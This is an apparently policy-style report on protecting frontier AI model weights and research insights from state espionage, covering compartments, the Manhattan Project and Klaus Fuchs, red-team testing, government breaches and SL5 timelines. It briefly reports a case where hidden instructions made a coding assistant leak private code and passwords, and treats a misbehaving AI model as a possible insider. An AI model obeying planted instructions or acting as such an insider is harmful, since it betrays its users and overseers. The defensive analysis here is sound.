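The experts agreed that compartments are essential and that human spies are among the main threats. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielding essential, but some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive. The experts also disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the lost productivity. Only one of the twenty was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how spies work than about how much research the restrictions would prevent.

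### Dividing research into compartments

A company first has to decide which insights deserve a compartment. RAND leaves this choice to companies but suggests they consider factors such as how many people need the insight, how widely it applies, how long it will stay valuable and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training technique that leaves no trace in a model's behaviour is therefore a good candidate, unlike a feature every customer can see, although the engineering behind that feature may be worth hiding. The company should also consider protecting knowledge of which approaches failed, since this is useful to a rival and researchers may not think of it as secret.

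Each compartment needs an owner, who keeps the list of members. The owner should not admit people just because they are senior or curious, and should remove members when they move to another project.

A company can compartmentalize code more easily than it can compartmentalize what employees tell each other. At ISL3, it can store the parts of a secret method separately and have its systems assemble them only while a job is running, so engineers can start a training run without being able to read the whole method. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who takes over one team's servers cannot read another team's files.

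RAND gives the example of a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the recipe team's leader sends a summary that answers the question. At ISL3, a member of the recipe compartment writes the summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

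At ISL5, the researcher does not know who works on the recipe. The researcher sends the question through an administrative office, two members of the compartment write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people deliver it on a drive. An exchange that used to take minutes might take days, and the researcher may then need to ask a follow-up question.

Companies can also trace leaks by giving each group a slightly different version of a document. RAND suggests altering training recipes in this way, but an honest colleague might then waste an expensive experiment on a false setting.

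Publication is the easiest channel to close. RAND introduces formal review of papers, blog posts and social media at ISL4, but a company can start much earlier, since a published method is available to everyone. A sensible reviewer would delay a paper until rivals have found the method or it no longer matters. Stopping publication altogether is riskier, because rivals can learn from the silence. American scientists began withholding papers on uranium fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

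### One method known to 12, 60 or 400 people

Suppose a company with 400 researchers discovers a training method that greatly reduces its computing costs. It could tell only the 12 people who developed it, the 60 who work on training, or everyone. The table assumes that each person who knows the method has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking it, deliberately or not, and a 1 per cent chance per year of finding a major improvement to it. It also assumes that 15 per cent of staff leave each year. All three figures are invented.

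| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year | People who leave with the knowledge | Chance of a major improvement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | About 2 | 11% |
| 60 | 26% | 9 | 45% |
| 400 | 87% | 60 | 98% |

If all 400 people know the method, the company will probably lose the secret within about a year. Restricting it to 12 people makes a leak unlikely but also gives up most of the chance of an improvement. Other teams may spend months reinventing the method or designing experiments that conflict with it. If the two people who leave are the ones who understand the method best, the company may struggle to repair it.

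The trade-off is probably less severe than the table suggests, because the people who work with a method are the most likely to improve it. The 60 training specialists might find nearly as many improvements as all 400 people would, while including the other 340 would mostly add risk. This is the best argument for compartments of moderate size. However, a foreign intelligence service will look for the person who is easiest to recruit, so the chance of a leak to a determined state could be much higher than 26 per cent. Even at the 26 per cent rate, the chance of a leak from the group of 60 rises to 59 per cent over three years.

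### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is the best-known attempt to compartmentalize research. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let people have secret information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as they needed. Officials divided factory blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most of the workers who produced uranium and plutonium did not know what the materials were for.

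The rules also applied between laboratories. In June 1943, Groves and two leading scientists agreed on what information the Chicago laboratory could share with the one at Los Alamos, which was designing the bomb. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and excluded subjects such as the reactors that would produce plutonium.

Many scientists hated this policy. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from seeing that they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. Nobody can check this figure, and Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics, but more moderate colleagues also complained. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wanted to exempt more people from the rules, and Groves's own scientific adviser worried that the agreement of June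 1943 might be too strict. Edward Condon, the deputy director of Los Alamos, resigned after about a month, writing that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back", as Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*.

Los Alamos became an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists read any document that would help their work, and held a weekly colloquium where they discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves considered this a serious risk. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists to the colloquium but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites. In return for this freedom, the scientists lived behind fences, had their letters read by censors and could rarely travel.

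### How Soviet spies obtained the design

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, was already a spy when he arrived at Los Alamos. He had offered Britain's atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1941 because he believed it had a right to know about the project, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. Britain had cleared him for secret work even though he had been a member of the Communist Party.

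From August 1944, Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, mainly on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. He gave his results to a courier, whom the Nuclear Museum identifies as Harry Gold. Smithsonian magazine reports that they included sketches and dimensions of the bomb. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, also passed on information about implosion. Neither spy knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. A third source at Los Alamos, David Greenglass, was an army sergeant.

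American agents caught Soviet sources at the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but they discovered none of the spying at Los Alamos until after the war. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950.

Stricter compartments, in place of Oppenheimer's openness, would probably have kept some information from Hall and Greenglass, and might have limited what Fuchs learned about the rest of the bomb. But Fuchs would still have known how implosion worked, because his job was to calculate it. He had also worked on uranium enrichment in New York before moving to Los Alamos, so he had seen two of the project's most important parts. RAND's ISL5 rules would make such a transfer rare and might require a waiting period, though a physicist would still remember the earlier work afterward.

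The compartments kept most of the project's tens of thousands of workers from knowing anything very useful, and American investigators found no German espionage against the project during the war. The compartments were much less effective against a state that already had a sympathizer among the few people who had to know the secrets.

Even by conservative estimates, Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union two years in developing an atomic bomb, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, so on that estimate the American monopoly lasted four years instead of six. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors after receiving the design, but an AI company's rival may already have the chips and staff to try a stolen method the same week.

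### Whether the secrets last long enough

Critics of secrecy argue that AI ideas spread too quickly for it to be worthwhile. Many researchers are working on the same problems, so a method that one company hides may soon occur to another. One measure of how fast others catch up is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using a different measure in September, put the gap at about 4.4 months.

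Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show how others can rediscover a secret method. OpenAI released its first in September 2024 without explaining how it trained it. DeepSeek's R1 caught up 130 days later, by Raschka's measure, and DeepSeek published its method. Once OpenAI showed that the idea worked, others knew what to look for. But this is not a clear example of rediscovery, because American agencies say DeepSeek also used distillation.

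The open-weight gap is therefore a poor measure of how long a secret lasts. A rival can match a model's score without learning the secret behind it, by distilling the model, finding a different method or using more chips. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make their true lead longer. Some of the catching up may also be due to leaks, which would be a reason for more secrecy.

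Whether compartments increase a lead depends on how the rival makes progress. Suppose a company is three months ahead and compartments slow its research by 10 per cent. If the rival makes all its own discoveries at the company's original pace, the company loses 1.2 months of its lead every year, and the rival catches up in two and a half years. If the rival can only copy the company's methods, which leak after three months, it slows down too, and the company can double its lead by keeping each method secret for six months. Real rivals do some of both, in proportions that outsiders don't know.

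The value of a few months' lead also depends on how many chips the rival has. RAND cites research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are three months out of date needs about 30 per cent more computing power. A rival with plenty of chips can use more of them, but one that is short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls, may have to train a weaker model, so secrecy and export controls reinforce each other.

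Three months could matter much more in some fields or at some times. That might be long enough to repair vulnerable software before others can attack it, and the reported pause in code-breaking research seems to reflect similar thinking. If AI made research four times as fast, a three-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old speed. There is therefore a strong case for strict compartments around methods that automate AI research or create a dangerous capability, and around a few others that rivals could not easily infer. The case is weak for most research, because compartments would certainly delay the company's own work and a rival may find the method anyway.

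### When AI does more of the research

A company could let far fewer people know its research methods if AI systems did nearly all of its research, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft for. AI agents do not change employers or meet strangers at conferences, and a company can run a separate group of them inside each compartment. In the earlier example, 12 people with thousands of agents might find as many improvements as 60 people do now, with a much smaller chance that a person leaks the methods.

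However, the agents create new ways for insights to leak. They record their reasoning in logs that a hacker can copy, whereas human researchers leave much of theirs unwritten. If a company trains a model on its research documents, the weights may contain the methods, and anyone who steals or queries the model might extract them. RAND therefore wants companies to review any such training at ISL2 and above.

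An AI assistant that can read every team's files may also reveal one team's secrets to another, even if nobody intends it. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, leak code and passwords from private repositories. An assistant should have no more access than the person using it, so a company cannot have one assistant that can read every team's files for everyone.

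Automation would therefore move much of the risk from people to computers. This would help a company with an isolated network, because it can guard the logs alongside the weights, but it could make theft easier at a company whose agents work on ordinary connected systems. Rivals' agents would also rediscover methods faster, so secrets might not last as long.

A very small group also leaves few people who could notice dangerous or dishonest research and object to it. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but a whistleblower in a compartment of 12 is easy to identify. The company would need to give somebody outside the group, such as a cleared government inspector, the right to inspect the research.

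## Testing whether the protection works

A company can meet every requirement in a security standard and still have its model weights stolen, because a standard lists defences against the attacks its writers knew about and an intelligence service looks for others. A standard cannot require engineers to repair a flaw that only the attacker knows about. RAND points out that skilled attackers regularly find software flaws years before anyone reports them, so a capable state probably has several ready to use at any time.

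Strong protection in one area also does not make up for weak protection in another. If a researcher has left a copy of the weights on an ordinary server, a thief can take that copy without breaking into the shielded enclave.

A company that has never noticed a theft may just be bad at detecting them. To learn whether its defences work, it needs people to try to break in.

### From self-assessment to attacks by government specialists

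The table lists five ways of checking a company's security, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest. A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Missing measures and known flaws | Whatever staff overlook or prefer not to report | None |
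| Outside audit | Rules that staff do not follow | Attacks that the auditor's standard does not cover | A contract, or a law that requires audits |
| Accreditation with repeat inspection | Faults in the site, including later changes | Unknown flaws, and spies who passed vetting | An official who can forbid use of the site |
| Commercial red team | Working routes to the weights | Routes that need secret tools or years of preparation | The company's consent |
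| Exercise by intelligence agencies | Routes open to a state | Methods that agencies may not use or will not reveal | The company's consent, or a law |

Staff know their own systems best and can check them every day, but they are judging their own work. At SL1, RAND expects only an internal review, done at least once a year. The SL5 draft lets a company's security chief accredit its buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

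An outside auditor is more independent but may spend much of the time reviewing documents. One industry guide, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, includes a check on whether a company arranges independent assessments. The auditor looks at whether the company keeps a list of relevant standards, whether managers oversee the assessors' independence and whether audits happen every year. A company could pass this check even if one of its employees were a spy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* calls for more, including assessors who understand AI and, where applicable, simulated attacks.

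Accreditation is stronger because an official can keep the site closed until the company fixes the site's faults. Repeat inspections are necessary because somebody may later drill a hole for a cable or connect a new printer. RAND considers government accreditation unnecessary even at SL5. But without accreditation, or a regulator with similar powers, nobody outside the company can stop it from using an unsafe site.

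### What red teams can show

From SL3 upwards, RAND expects a company to hire an elite outside team and pay it enough to attempt complicated attacks. The team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can also imitate a disloyal insider. At SL4, its members should have experience dealing with foreign intelligence services. Some testers start next to the weights and look for ways to get them out. To check that the protected area is isolated, the company also runs software inside it that keeps trying to contact the internet.

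RAND wants testers to attack each layer of security separately. Suppose four independent layers each stop 80 per cent of attacks. Together they let through about one attack in 600, but if three of them fail unnoticed, one attack in five gets through. A red team that made a single attempt from outside would still have an 80 per cent chance of failing, and the company might conclude that its security was working.

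Two teams working independently can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and they have five in common, the estimated total is about 60, of which the teams have found 30. The true total is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

Companies also need a way to judge the testers. *Testing the testers*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports that buyers had no independent way to check whether a firm understood the AI systems it was testing. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, has introduced an accreditation for this work.

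### Exercises by intelligence agencies

Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. They would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insider logins. The results would be the best available evidence of how well a company could withstand an attack by a state.

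A successful attack would prove that a route exists, but a failed one would be only weak evidence that none does. If the agencies had an even chance of success in each quarterly test, all four attempts would still fail in one year out of 16. Even 12 failures over three years would be compatible with a one-in-five chance of success per attempt. The opponent in the SL5 draft also has about 1,000 people and years to prepare, far more than an agency could spare for a quarterly test.

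The agencies would also have a reason to hold back their best tools. If they use a secret software flaw in a test, the company has to fix it, possibly with help from the software's maker, and the agencies can then no longer use it against foreign targets. They can partly avoid this by starting with the access such a flaw would provide and testing whether the remaining layers hold. The agencies also cannot blackmail a real engineer or threaten an engineer's family, so the test provides little evidence of how well the company would withstand coercion, one of the methods a foreign service is most likely to use.

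Breaking into a company without permission is a crime, and American law restricts what the CIA may do at home. The agencies would therefore need the company's consent or a new law. NSPM-11 allows agencies to offer joint exercises, but only to willing companies. Compulsory tests have a precedent in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock armed attacks on American nuclear plants at least once every three years, and a plant must promptly deal with any serious weakness.

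The company could avoid endangering the real weights in an exercise by setting up a file of random numbers as the target, with the same size and protection as the weights. The agencies' report would be more dangerous than the exercise itself. It would describe the best ways to break into the company, so only a few people should have copies.

### Turning findings into repairs

A test improves security only if somebody has to act on the results. For a critical finding, the company should first block the route the testers used, even if this interrupts research, and then repair the flaw and look for the same mistake elsewhere. The original testers should then attack again. RAND's SL3 measures set a deadline of two days for installing critical software updates on employees' devices and seven days on systems in daily use.

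Some flaws take much longer to repair. If the fault is in an accelerator's circuits, the company may have to wait years for the next generation of chips. Until then, it can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access or lowering the limit on outgoing data. A named executive should accept the remaining risk in writing, for a fixed period, so that a temporary exception does not become permanent.

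Nevo wants rapid fixes for critical findings to be mandatory. A separate body should enforce this, so that engineers can speak openly to the testers.

### Four losses from government systems

The US government has more experience of keeping secrets from hostile states than any AI company, but it has suffered serious losses.

#### The personnel files

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then kept the government's vetting records, discovered that hackers had stolen 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the background investigations of 21.5 million people. Most observers blame hackers working with the Chinese government.

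The attackers first got into OPM's network in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM learned of a breach only in March 2014, when outsiders noticed data leaving the network. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that while OPM watched one intruder, another used a contractor's login to enter on 7 May. OPM expelled the first on 27 May and believed it had solved the problem, but the second stayed and stole the vetting files that summer. OPM found the first sign of this second intruder on 15 April 2015, more than 11 months after the break-in.

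The main safeguard OPM lacked was a second login step for remote users, which federal agencies were already supposed to have. According to SecurityWeek, OPM's own inspector general had been giving warnings about serious weaknesses in its computer security from 2005 or earlier. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the theft was preventable. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes the report as blaming "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". Republican staff wrote the report about an agency under a Democratic president, which may explain some of its harshness. But the login step was a basic measure that OPM introduced too late.

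An intelligence source asked Krebs on Security whether the intruders could also have altered files to give their own agents clearances, and the site had not received a good answer. The same question would apply to any system that stored vetting files on AI researchers.

#### Edward Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Top Secret NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the agency in Hawaii. Snowden had a clearance and worked inside secure government buildings. The limits on how much one administrator could copy alone failed, and so did the monitoring of such copying. The NSA had not yet installed its latest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site.

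Snowden apparently started copying on a large scale in the summer of 2012, so it went undiscovered for most of a year. The NSA then introduced a two-person rule for administrators. Officials said they might never know everything he had taken.

#### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so about three years may have passed between the loss and its exposure, though the NSA may have known about the loss earlier. In 2017, criminals and states used one of the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and NotPetya cost more than $10 billion.

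The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. According to one theory, an operator left them on an outside computer during a mission. Courts have convicted two people who took large amounts of secret NSA material home, but prosecutors have not publicly linked either of them to the group. However the group got the tools, the NSA failed to control the copies.

#### The open-source intelligence system

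In November 2026, American officials revealed that hackers had entered a system for analysing public information, such as news, satellite images and commercial data. The breach affected the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Investigators suspected China but did not know who was responsible. Officials have not disclosed which safeguard failed or how long the hackers went unnoticed.

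The hackers did not reach classified information, but a security adviser quoted in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) pointed out that analysts' searches could reveal what American intelligence is interested in and what it is missing. Such a system is also hard to secure because it has to connect to the public internet. In 2024, RAND thought it infeasible to use standard commercial products and methods to defend any internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

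### What this record supports

On a pessimistic reading, government standards do not stop the best attackers. The NSA probably has as much expertise as any organisation in the world, yet it lost both secret documents and tools. An AI company that copies its rules may not do any better.

The more hopeful reading is that the top standard has held up fairly well against outsiders. OPM's vetting files and the system breached in 2026 were on unclassified networks. Snowden was an insider, and the hacking tools may have leaked through an insider's mistake. No public evidence from the four cases shows a foreign service breaking into an isolated, classified network from outside.

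But outsiders have broken into such networks. In 2008, malicious software on a flash drive spread from a military laptop into the Pentagon's classified networks, and the clean-up took more than a year. The government may have kept other breaches secret or failed to discover them. Nobody outside the government knows how many attacks the classified networks have resisted either, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the public cases.

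SL5 must also withstand insiders. The Klaus Fuchs case showed decades ago that a state could obtain the most closely guarded American research through one well-placed person. The record therefore supports isolating the weights, but it gives little reason to think that clearances and secure buildings alone can stop an insider.

An AI company might still be able to protect weights better than the NSA protected its documents. Employees rarely need to copy the weights, so the company can require two people for every transfer and limit what leaves the enclave. The documents Snowden took were more like research insights, which many people need to read and can easily carry away.

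The personnel theft suggests that organisations often fail to follow the rules they already have. Ordinary audits are therefore worth paying for, even though they cannot find a state's secret methods.

### How AI changed the test in 2026

AI systems became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, which helped both attackers and defenders. The hackers who entered the intelligence agencies' system apparently used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had made public in July to help organisations defend themselves. Researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses, The Straits Times reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent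 than before but not a new kind of attack, and thought good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Defenders now find more flaws than they can easily repair. More than 100,000 had been publicly recorded for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Attackers exploited only about 1.4 per cent of them, but that is roughly 1,400 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

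Hasty repairs can themselves cause damage. In November, the NSA's internal classified network was down for days. The Director of National Intelligence blamed the rush to repair flaws, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). An AI company would need to test each update on a copy of its system before installing it, even though attackers might already be exploiting the flaw.

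As a result, a successful security test now goes out of date sooner. A system that withstood a red team in January may be vulnerable to the AI tools available in June, even if nobody has changed it. Companies should repeat the software part of the test whenever a much stronger model appears. The results of formal verification last longer, because a valid proof that a program has no memory errors still holds when attackers get better tools.

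AI also blurs RAND's grades of attacker, which depend partly on staff and budget. A criminal group with good AI agents may be able to do work that used to require an intelligence service. Red teams should therefore use the best AI they can get, or they will underestimate the attackers.

Frontier companies have some advantages over attackers when testing their own defences. They can use their newest models before anyone else has access to them, and they can give a model the full source code of a weight enclave, which an outside attacker would first have to steal. The advantage is smaller for ordinary business software, which attackers can also buy and study. AI also cannot remove the risk that an employee takes a bribe.

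### Signs that a programme is failing

An overseer, such as a regulator, should not wait for a theft to become public. Trouble often shows earlier:

- Serious findings stay open past their deadlines or keep coming back, like the warnings from OPM's inspector general.
- Outsiders discover intrusions before the company does, or its security team fails to notice most of what a red team does.
- Temporary exceptions to important rules have no end date.
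- Executives restrict the tests, for instance by excluding suppliers, demanding advance notice or refusing to provide an insider's login.
- Nobody can produce a complete list of the copies of the weights and the people who can reach them.
- Employees report hardly any suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, in which other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.
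- Red teams never find anything serious, which for a large and changing system more likely means that the tests are weak.

A company that knows these signs can hide them. It might reclassify a critical flaw as minor to meet a deadline, or mark it as repaired after changing only the part that the testers used. The overseer should therefore choose a random sample of the flaws marked as repaired and have the testers attack them again. If three out of ten attacks still work, the company's other reports of repairs deserve little trust.

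## Working out how long preparation takes

A company can't test a protected site until it has been built, and the slowest parts of the work take years. Published estimates of the time needed range from six months to five years, mainly because they cover different stages.

### What the published estimates measure

RAND (2024) gave the longest figure, writing that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", which would mean 2029 if the work had begun at once. RAND offered five years only as an example and published no calculation to support it. It named three kinds of work to begin soon: physical limits on outgoing data, isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that can run a model without ever releasing its weights. The hardware probably accounts for most of the five years, because RAND knew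 of no existing version of it. None of this work requires a scientific breakthrough, since RAND excluded measures that need novel research from its list for SL5.

In 2025, Nevo proposed that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years. By the end, the government would have the tools to reach SL5 quickly, but would not necessarily have protected any models.

The SL5 Task Force's figures, the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activation within six months, are targets. The group chose them partly based on when it expects companies to need the protection, so they are weak evidence of what is feasible. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the project, puts activation at three to six months.

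| Estimate | When the clock starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: perhaps five years | Serious work begins | The defences are in use |
| Nevo: two to three years | The government launches a national effort | The tools for SL5 exist |
| Task Force: by 2028 or 2029 | The group starts work in 2025 | Companies could adopt SL5 if they chose |
| Task Force: within six months | A prepared company decides to switch | The company operates at SL5 |

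All four could be right. If a national effort had started in mid-2025 and taken three years, the tools would exist by mid-2028. A company that had built its site in the meantime could then switch by the end of 2028, four and a half years after RAND's estimate. But no effort on that scale began in 2025. The closest equivalent, NSPM-11, came a year later and offers help only to companies that want it.

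Companies' recent progress is another reason for caution. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). These are informal judgements by different people, and the companies have grown enormously, which makes any level harder to maintain. Still, the judgements suggest that the leading companies have risen by at most one level in almost three years, and the next two levels are much harder to reach.

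### The critical path

To estimate how long preparation will take, planners look for the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Adding up the time for every task would give too long an estimate, because some tasks can overlap. A company can vet staff while builders pour concrete, for example. But some tasks have to wait for others, so the longest task alone would give too short an estimate. Nobody can install chips in a building without a roof. A delay on the critical path delays the finish, while other tasks have some slack, which is the time they can lose without affecting the final date.

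Suppose the government and one company commit themselves in January 2027, have the money, and start everything at once. As a first version, using rounded figures for staff, buildings and chips:

- New chips with the security features in the SL5 draft take 36 months. This is at the short end of the likely range.
- The building takes 24 months.
- Hiring, sponsoring and vetting the staff takes 12 months.
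- Installation and testing take another 9 months, and cannot start until the rest is ready.

When the chips arrive in January 2030, the building has been finished for a year and the staff have been ready for two. The site is ready in October 2030. If the company uses existing chips, the building becomes the slowest part and the site is ready in October 2029. Doing the same tasks one after another would take 81 months, until October 2033.

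Preparing by the earlier date would provide less protection. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires the new chip features, whereas RAND's SL5 benchmark would accept a completely isolated network instead of special hardware. A site with existing chips might therefore meet RAND's benchmark but not the draft standard.

October 2029 would narrowly meet the Task Force's target, but October 2030 would miss it. To have new chips installed and tested by the end of 2029, a company would have needed to request them by about April 2026, within weeks of the draft's publication. Moving the company's researchers and projects into the finished site could push either October date back by up to six months, though some of the move could overlap with testing.

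### Which delays matter

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Ready with new chips | Ready with existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2030 | October 2029 |
| Staff take 24 months | October 2030 | October 2029 |
| The building is 6 months late | October 2030 | April 2030 |
| Money for the building comes a year late | October 2030 | October 2030 |
| The chip request misses a generation, which adds two years | October 2032 | October 2029 |
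| Testers find a flaw that takes 6 months to repair | April 2031 | April 2030 |
| Everything starts a year late | October 2031 | October 2030 |

In this example, clearances could take twice as long without changing either date, although slow clearances are a common complaint. They would matter if a small site were ready within a year, or if the government refused to sponsor the staff at all.

With new chips, funding for the building can also arrive a year late without delaying completion, but a year's delay in funding the chips' security features would push completion back. This makes it awkward to oversee the programme through its budget, because the schedule depends on early design work that costs far less than the building.

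A delay in deciding normally delays preparation by the same amount. The setback can be much longer if the chip maker settles the architecture of its next generation of chips in the meantime. A company that decided in April instead of January could then finish 27 months later. If the programme needs a new law, the wait for Congress to pass it comes first.

Both dates are somewhat optimistic. If the chips have a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time, and installation and testing have a 70 per cent chance of finishing within nine months, the chance of both happening is only about 50 per cent. The example also treats the building and the chips as separate tasks, although the architects need to know how much power and cooling the chips will require. If they guess wrong, builders will have to cut into finished shielding.

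### Ways to shorten the path

The cheapest way to save time is to overlap tasks more. A company can order transformers before the building's design is final, and install equipment in one finished hall while builders work on the next. By doing this, it risks paying for parts that do not fit and having construction workers close to sensitive equipment.

If using an existing government site halved the building time to 12 months, a site with existing chips could be ready in October 2028, though the company would have to accept the site's location and electricity supply. The date for a site with new chips would stay the same. Ordinary building approvals also cause delay, and Thiergart suggests exempting companies that reach a certain security level from some building regulations, or giving them cheaper power.

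A small pilot site would be quicker still. If it took 12 months to build and 6 to equip and test, it could be ready by July 2028. Thiergart's team already plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page that recruits researchers for the project. In an emergency, a company could move a finished model into such a site, as Nevo proposes. But a spy may have copied the weights by then, and if the site could only run models, the company would have to either stop training the next one or continue somewhere less secure.

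Protecting only the most capable model reduces the number of chips, rooms and people involved, which makes a small site practical. But it leaves the company's other models exposed, including earlier versions of the same model that may be nearly as good. Research insights also remain exposed unless the people who develop them move into the site too. Some experts RAND interviewed thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

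AI could speed up the engineering, for example by checking circuit designs, writing proofs and searching code for flaws. If it cut a year from the design of the chips, the new-chip site would be ready in October 2029. Saving a second year on the chips would not make the site ready any sooner, because the building would then be the slowest part. AI also does little to speed up the delivery of a transformer or the manufacture of an advanced chip, which takes roughly three months. A company that uses AI to design its defences also has to trust the AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a possible insider, and one that had written the security software would be especially dangerous. People, or at least unrelated models, would have to check its work, which would use up some of the time saved.

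The nine months of installation and testing are on the critical path in both versions, so cutting them would bring the opening date forward. This is probably the worst place to save time, because a company that skips the tests does not know whether the site is secure.

### What to do in the meantime

Whatever the company chooses, its models will spend at least a year and a half, and probably three years or more, in places that cannot withstand a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures and thought most of them feasible within about a year. It generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next, but says those that need to climb several levels within a few years should start the slow measures in parallel.

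In the first 90 days, a company should find every copy of its weights, delete those it doesn't need and move the rest to a few monitored systems. It should then reduce the number of people with access. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The company can also require a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that guards the weights take effect, so that colleagues can see and block a malicious change. RAND lists this delay under SL4, but it needs no new hardware. The company should write a security plan and send its requirements to chip makers. The chip requirements come early because they start the longest task, even though they won't improve security for years. In the same period, the government can choose sites for a pilot and clear a few people at each company to receive classified warnings.

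During the rest of the first year, the company should replace direct access to the weights with software that lets staff use a model but not copy it. This will take time because RAND found that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internal workings, need full access. For researchers who have to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests at most 50 accounts, each limited to 1 gigabyte of output a month. Even if spies controlled all 50, they would need 40 months to take a 2-terabyte model, or 10 months if they compressed it to a quarter of its size. The company should also set up an insider-threat programme and independent layers of defence, hire an elite red team, and use the protections its existing chips offer. Meanwhile, the government can start vetting staff, begin work on the pilot, and reserve land, electricity and transformers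 for a full-scale site.

After the first year, the company can move its most sensitive work onto an isolated network, put hardware limits on outgoing data and open the pilot. It will also need many more security staff. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a company with 4,000 employees would need 200. SL4 requires at least ten people with hands-on experience of advanced state hacking operations. Such people are scarce, and every frontier company would be trying to hire them at once.

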